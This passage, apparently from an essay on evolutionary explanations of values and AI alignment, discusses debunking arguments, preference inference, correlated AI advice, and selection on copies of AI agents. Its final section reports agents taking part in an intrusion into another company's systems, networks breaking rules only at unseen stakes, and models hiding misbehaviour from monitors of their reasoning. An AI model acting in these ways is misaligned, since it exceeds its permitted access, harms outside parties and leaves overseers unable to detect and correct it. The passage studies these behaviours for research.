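Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider arguments that challenge values by pointing to their evolutionary origins. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to cause that belief. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that selection shaped our moral beliefs in a similar way, favouring those that helped people reproduce whether or not they were true. Philosophers have used such arguments against beliefs in retribution and in the special importance of our own species.

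This could matter for pairwise judgements, in which raters may express moral beliefs that favour their own group. But a debunking argument works only against a belief that could be mistaken. A father who wants his daughter to be safe is not making a claim about the world, so the origin of his love cannot show that he is mistaken. Some philosophers would extend this reply to morality because they think moral facts depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad answer that such views must still allow for moral error, and that a person who learned where a belief came from might drop it on reflection.

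Dale and Saad think these arguments could matter even if they are unsound, since an AI system with good values might come across one and abandon those values. Inferring a person's values correctly from behaviour would not prevent this. They recommend erring towards too little change in a powerful system's values, because a wrong change could be catastrophic, while overseers can correct a system that changes too little. They also suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed.

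*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People work out their preferences from reasons and values as they go, and sometimes have no preference between options that are good in very different ways, such as political freedom in one country and material security in another. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that are agreed on by everyone with a stake in the system. An assistant could then warn the woman about both the odds and the possible loss without first deciding whether loss aversion is a bias.

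It would still need to know something about what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an act is helpful involves estimating the other person's goals. To estimate them, they recommend treating apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and mental effort, and giving more weight to choices people made after long thought. This is a good way to interpret a hurried shopper's choices, but it would give wrong results for the animals that nest on the plateau, because more thinking time would not change an inherited rule that never served the individual.

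The remaining option is to ask people to reflect on what they want and rely on their answers. This requires no theory of how a want evolved, and it leaves the decision with the person who has to live with the result. People can be wrong about what they will choose or enjoy, and the way the assistant asks may influence their answers. But an assistant can ask about a particular decision, act on the answer and ask again later, which is much easier than working out what humanity would want under ideal conditions.

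Evolutionary explanations are most useful for deciding what to ask a person. An assistant could, for example, ask what the person would do if nobody would ever know, or explain the downsides of a suspected habit. The person's considered answer should count for more than the theory that prompted the question.

### When everyone gets the same advice

Satisfying each user's considered wants can still endanger users collectively. This is an inference from the shared-risk model, and none of these studies tested it.

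Suppose a village has 1,000 farmers, and each has a different human adviser who recommends a crop every year. Each adviser is wrong in 10% of years, independently of the others. A bag of seed grows into 2 bags after good advice and 0.1 after bad. An AI assistant then replaces the advisers. It is wrong in only 5% of years, but in those years it is wrong for everyone.

| | Separate advisers | One assistant | Two assistants with independent errors |
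|---|---|---|---|
| Each farmer's chance of bad advice | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Each farmer's average harvest per bag | 1.81 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Long-run yearly growth if the village shares its seed | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.87 |

Each farmer has good reason to prefer the assistant because it halves the risk. But a village that shares its seed grows more slowly with one assistant than with the old advisers, because in a bad year no neighbour has seed to spare. If the farmers never helped each other, each would do better with the assistant even in the long run, at 1.72 a year instead of 1.48. The assistant therefore does harm here by stopping seed sharing from working as insurance, which the farmers may not have known they had.

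A single assistant could protect the village by recommending different crops to different farmers, but if one crop had better odds, some farmers would get worse advice for the sake of the rest. Those farmers would be in the same position as the animals on the plateau, except that a designer would have put them in it, and they should at least be told. Using two equally good assistants with independent errors would not worsen any farmer's odds.

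Independent errors may be hard to find. In the Deep Value Benchmark, pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time. If each model had followed the value in 30% of cases, independently of the others, pairs would have agreed about 58% of the time. Models from different developers agreed nearly as often as models from the same one. Fish and colleagues found that a model's own attitude to risk predicted how often it gave bold advice, while the user's attitude had no detectable effect. However, the models saw only a short description of the dilemma, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the user's attitude had as large an effect as the model's. An assistant that asked users about themselves might give more varied advice.

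### Selection on copies of an AI agent

Selection can also act on AI systems. A training program may run many copies of an agent and keep those that succeed, and customers may go back to whichever copy did the last job well. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the valley and plateau model to this case. Each copy must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, for example when a user asks it to send a document to someone who may not be allowed to see it. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions for all copies alike, and only the copies that took it reproduce.

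As with the nests, if the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, 80% of the copies in the fastest-growing lineage complete it. If people never reward the task, the best share is zero, so the same principle can produce a strict rule against it. An agent that gives the two goals fixed weights cannot keep to such a rule, because a valuable enough task will outweigh the other goal.

Brennan and colleagues prefer an agent that learns how often people reward each action in each situation, a process they call socialization. Later training can undo it. Suppose an agent has seen people reward good conduct 100 times and then enters a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. The agent needs about 100 experiences there before it misbehaves more often than not, but it will probably have misbehaved at least once within the first 12.

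They also trained small neural networks in a simulated version of this choice. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes a network more likely to repeat rewarded actions. Each type trained either on its newest experience only or on its whole history. The networks went through 20,000 generations with simulated human rewards, then 3,000 in which only the task earned a reward. The two right-hand columns cover situations in which people never reward the task.

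| Network | Growth per generation, compared with the best possible | Breaks the rule at twice the highest stakes in training | Breaks the rule after task-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts rewards, whole history | 99.9% | 9% | 12% |
| Predicts rewards, newest only | 88% | 8% | Over 97% |
| REINFORCE, whole history | 33% | 69% | Never |
| REINFORCE, newest only | 27% | 83% | Always |

The REINFORCE networks learned what was best for an individual copy, so they moved towards always taking the action the environment rewarded more often, like the lineage that always nests in the valley. The networks that predicted rewards and kept their whole history had much the same information, but they came close to the mix that is best for a lineage.

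In Brennan and colleagues' model, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 89% if copies that break the rule when conduct is rewarded still leave a tenth as many successors as copies that keep it. It rises to 88% if all copies face the same judgement only half the time. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out agents that ask for clarification or manipulate whoever evaluates them. They also acknowledge that it can only move agents towards what an environment rewards, which may not be what people ought to value. Nobody has yet shown that language models behave this way, and they propose an experiment to find out.

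Gradient training shaped all of these networks, and the ones that matched the reward frequencies had simply learned to predict rewards. An observer who inferred preferences from their behaviour could easily conclude, wrongly, that a matching network wanted its lineage to grow or came from a process that selected lineages. Matching in an AI system is therefore weak evidence about both what the system wants and the process that shaped it.

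The REINFORCE network with a full history is more worrying. It broke the rule 69% of the time at twice the training stakes, but never at the training stakes themselves, even after 3,000 generations in which only the task was rewarded. An observer who saw it only at the training stakes would probably have concluded that it was firmly committed to good conduct.

One copy's behaviour may also be a poor guide to how the others behave. Brennan and colleagues describe an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, but investigators also recorded cases in which agents refused or held back. An observer who had followed only one agent could have concluded either that the agents were willing to intrude or that they were not. The incident doesn't show why the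 agents differed, which could have been due to chance or to what each had seen.

Researchers can investigate this more easily in AI systems than in squirrels, because they can start many copies from the same point and change one circumstance at a time. They can raise the stakes beyond those in training, or give each copy its own judge. They can also vary whether a copy has reason to think anyone is watching, though this is difficult to do convincingly. In one experiment that Brennan and colleagues cite, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.
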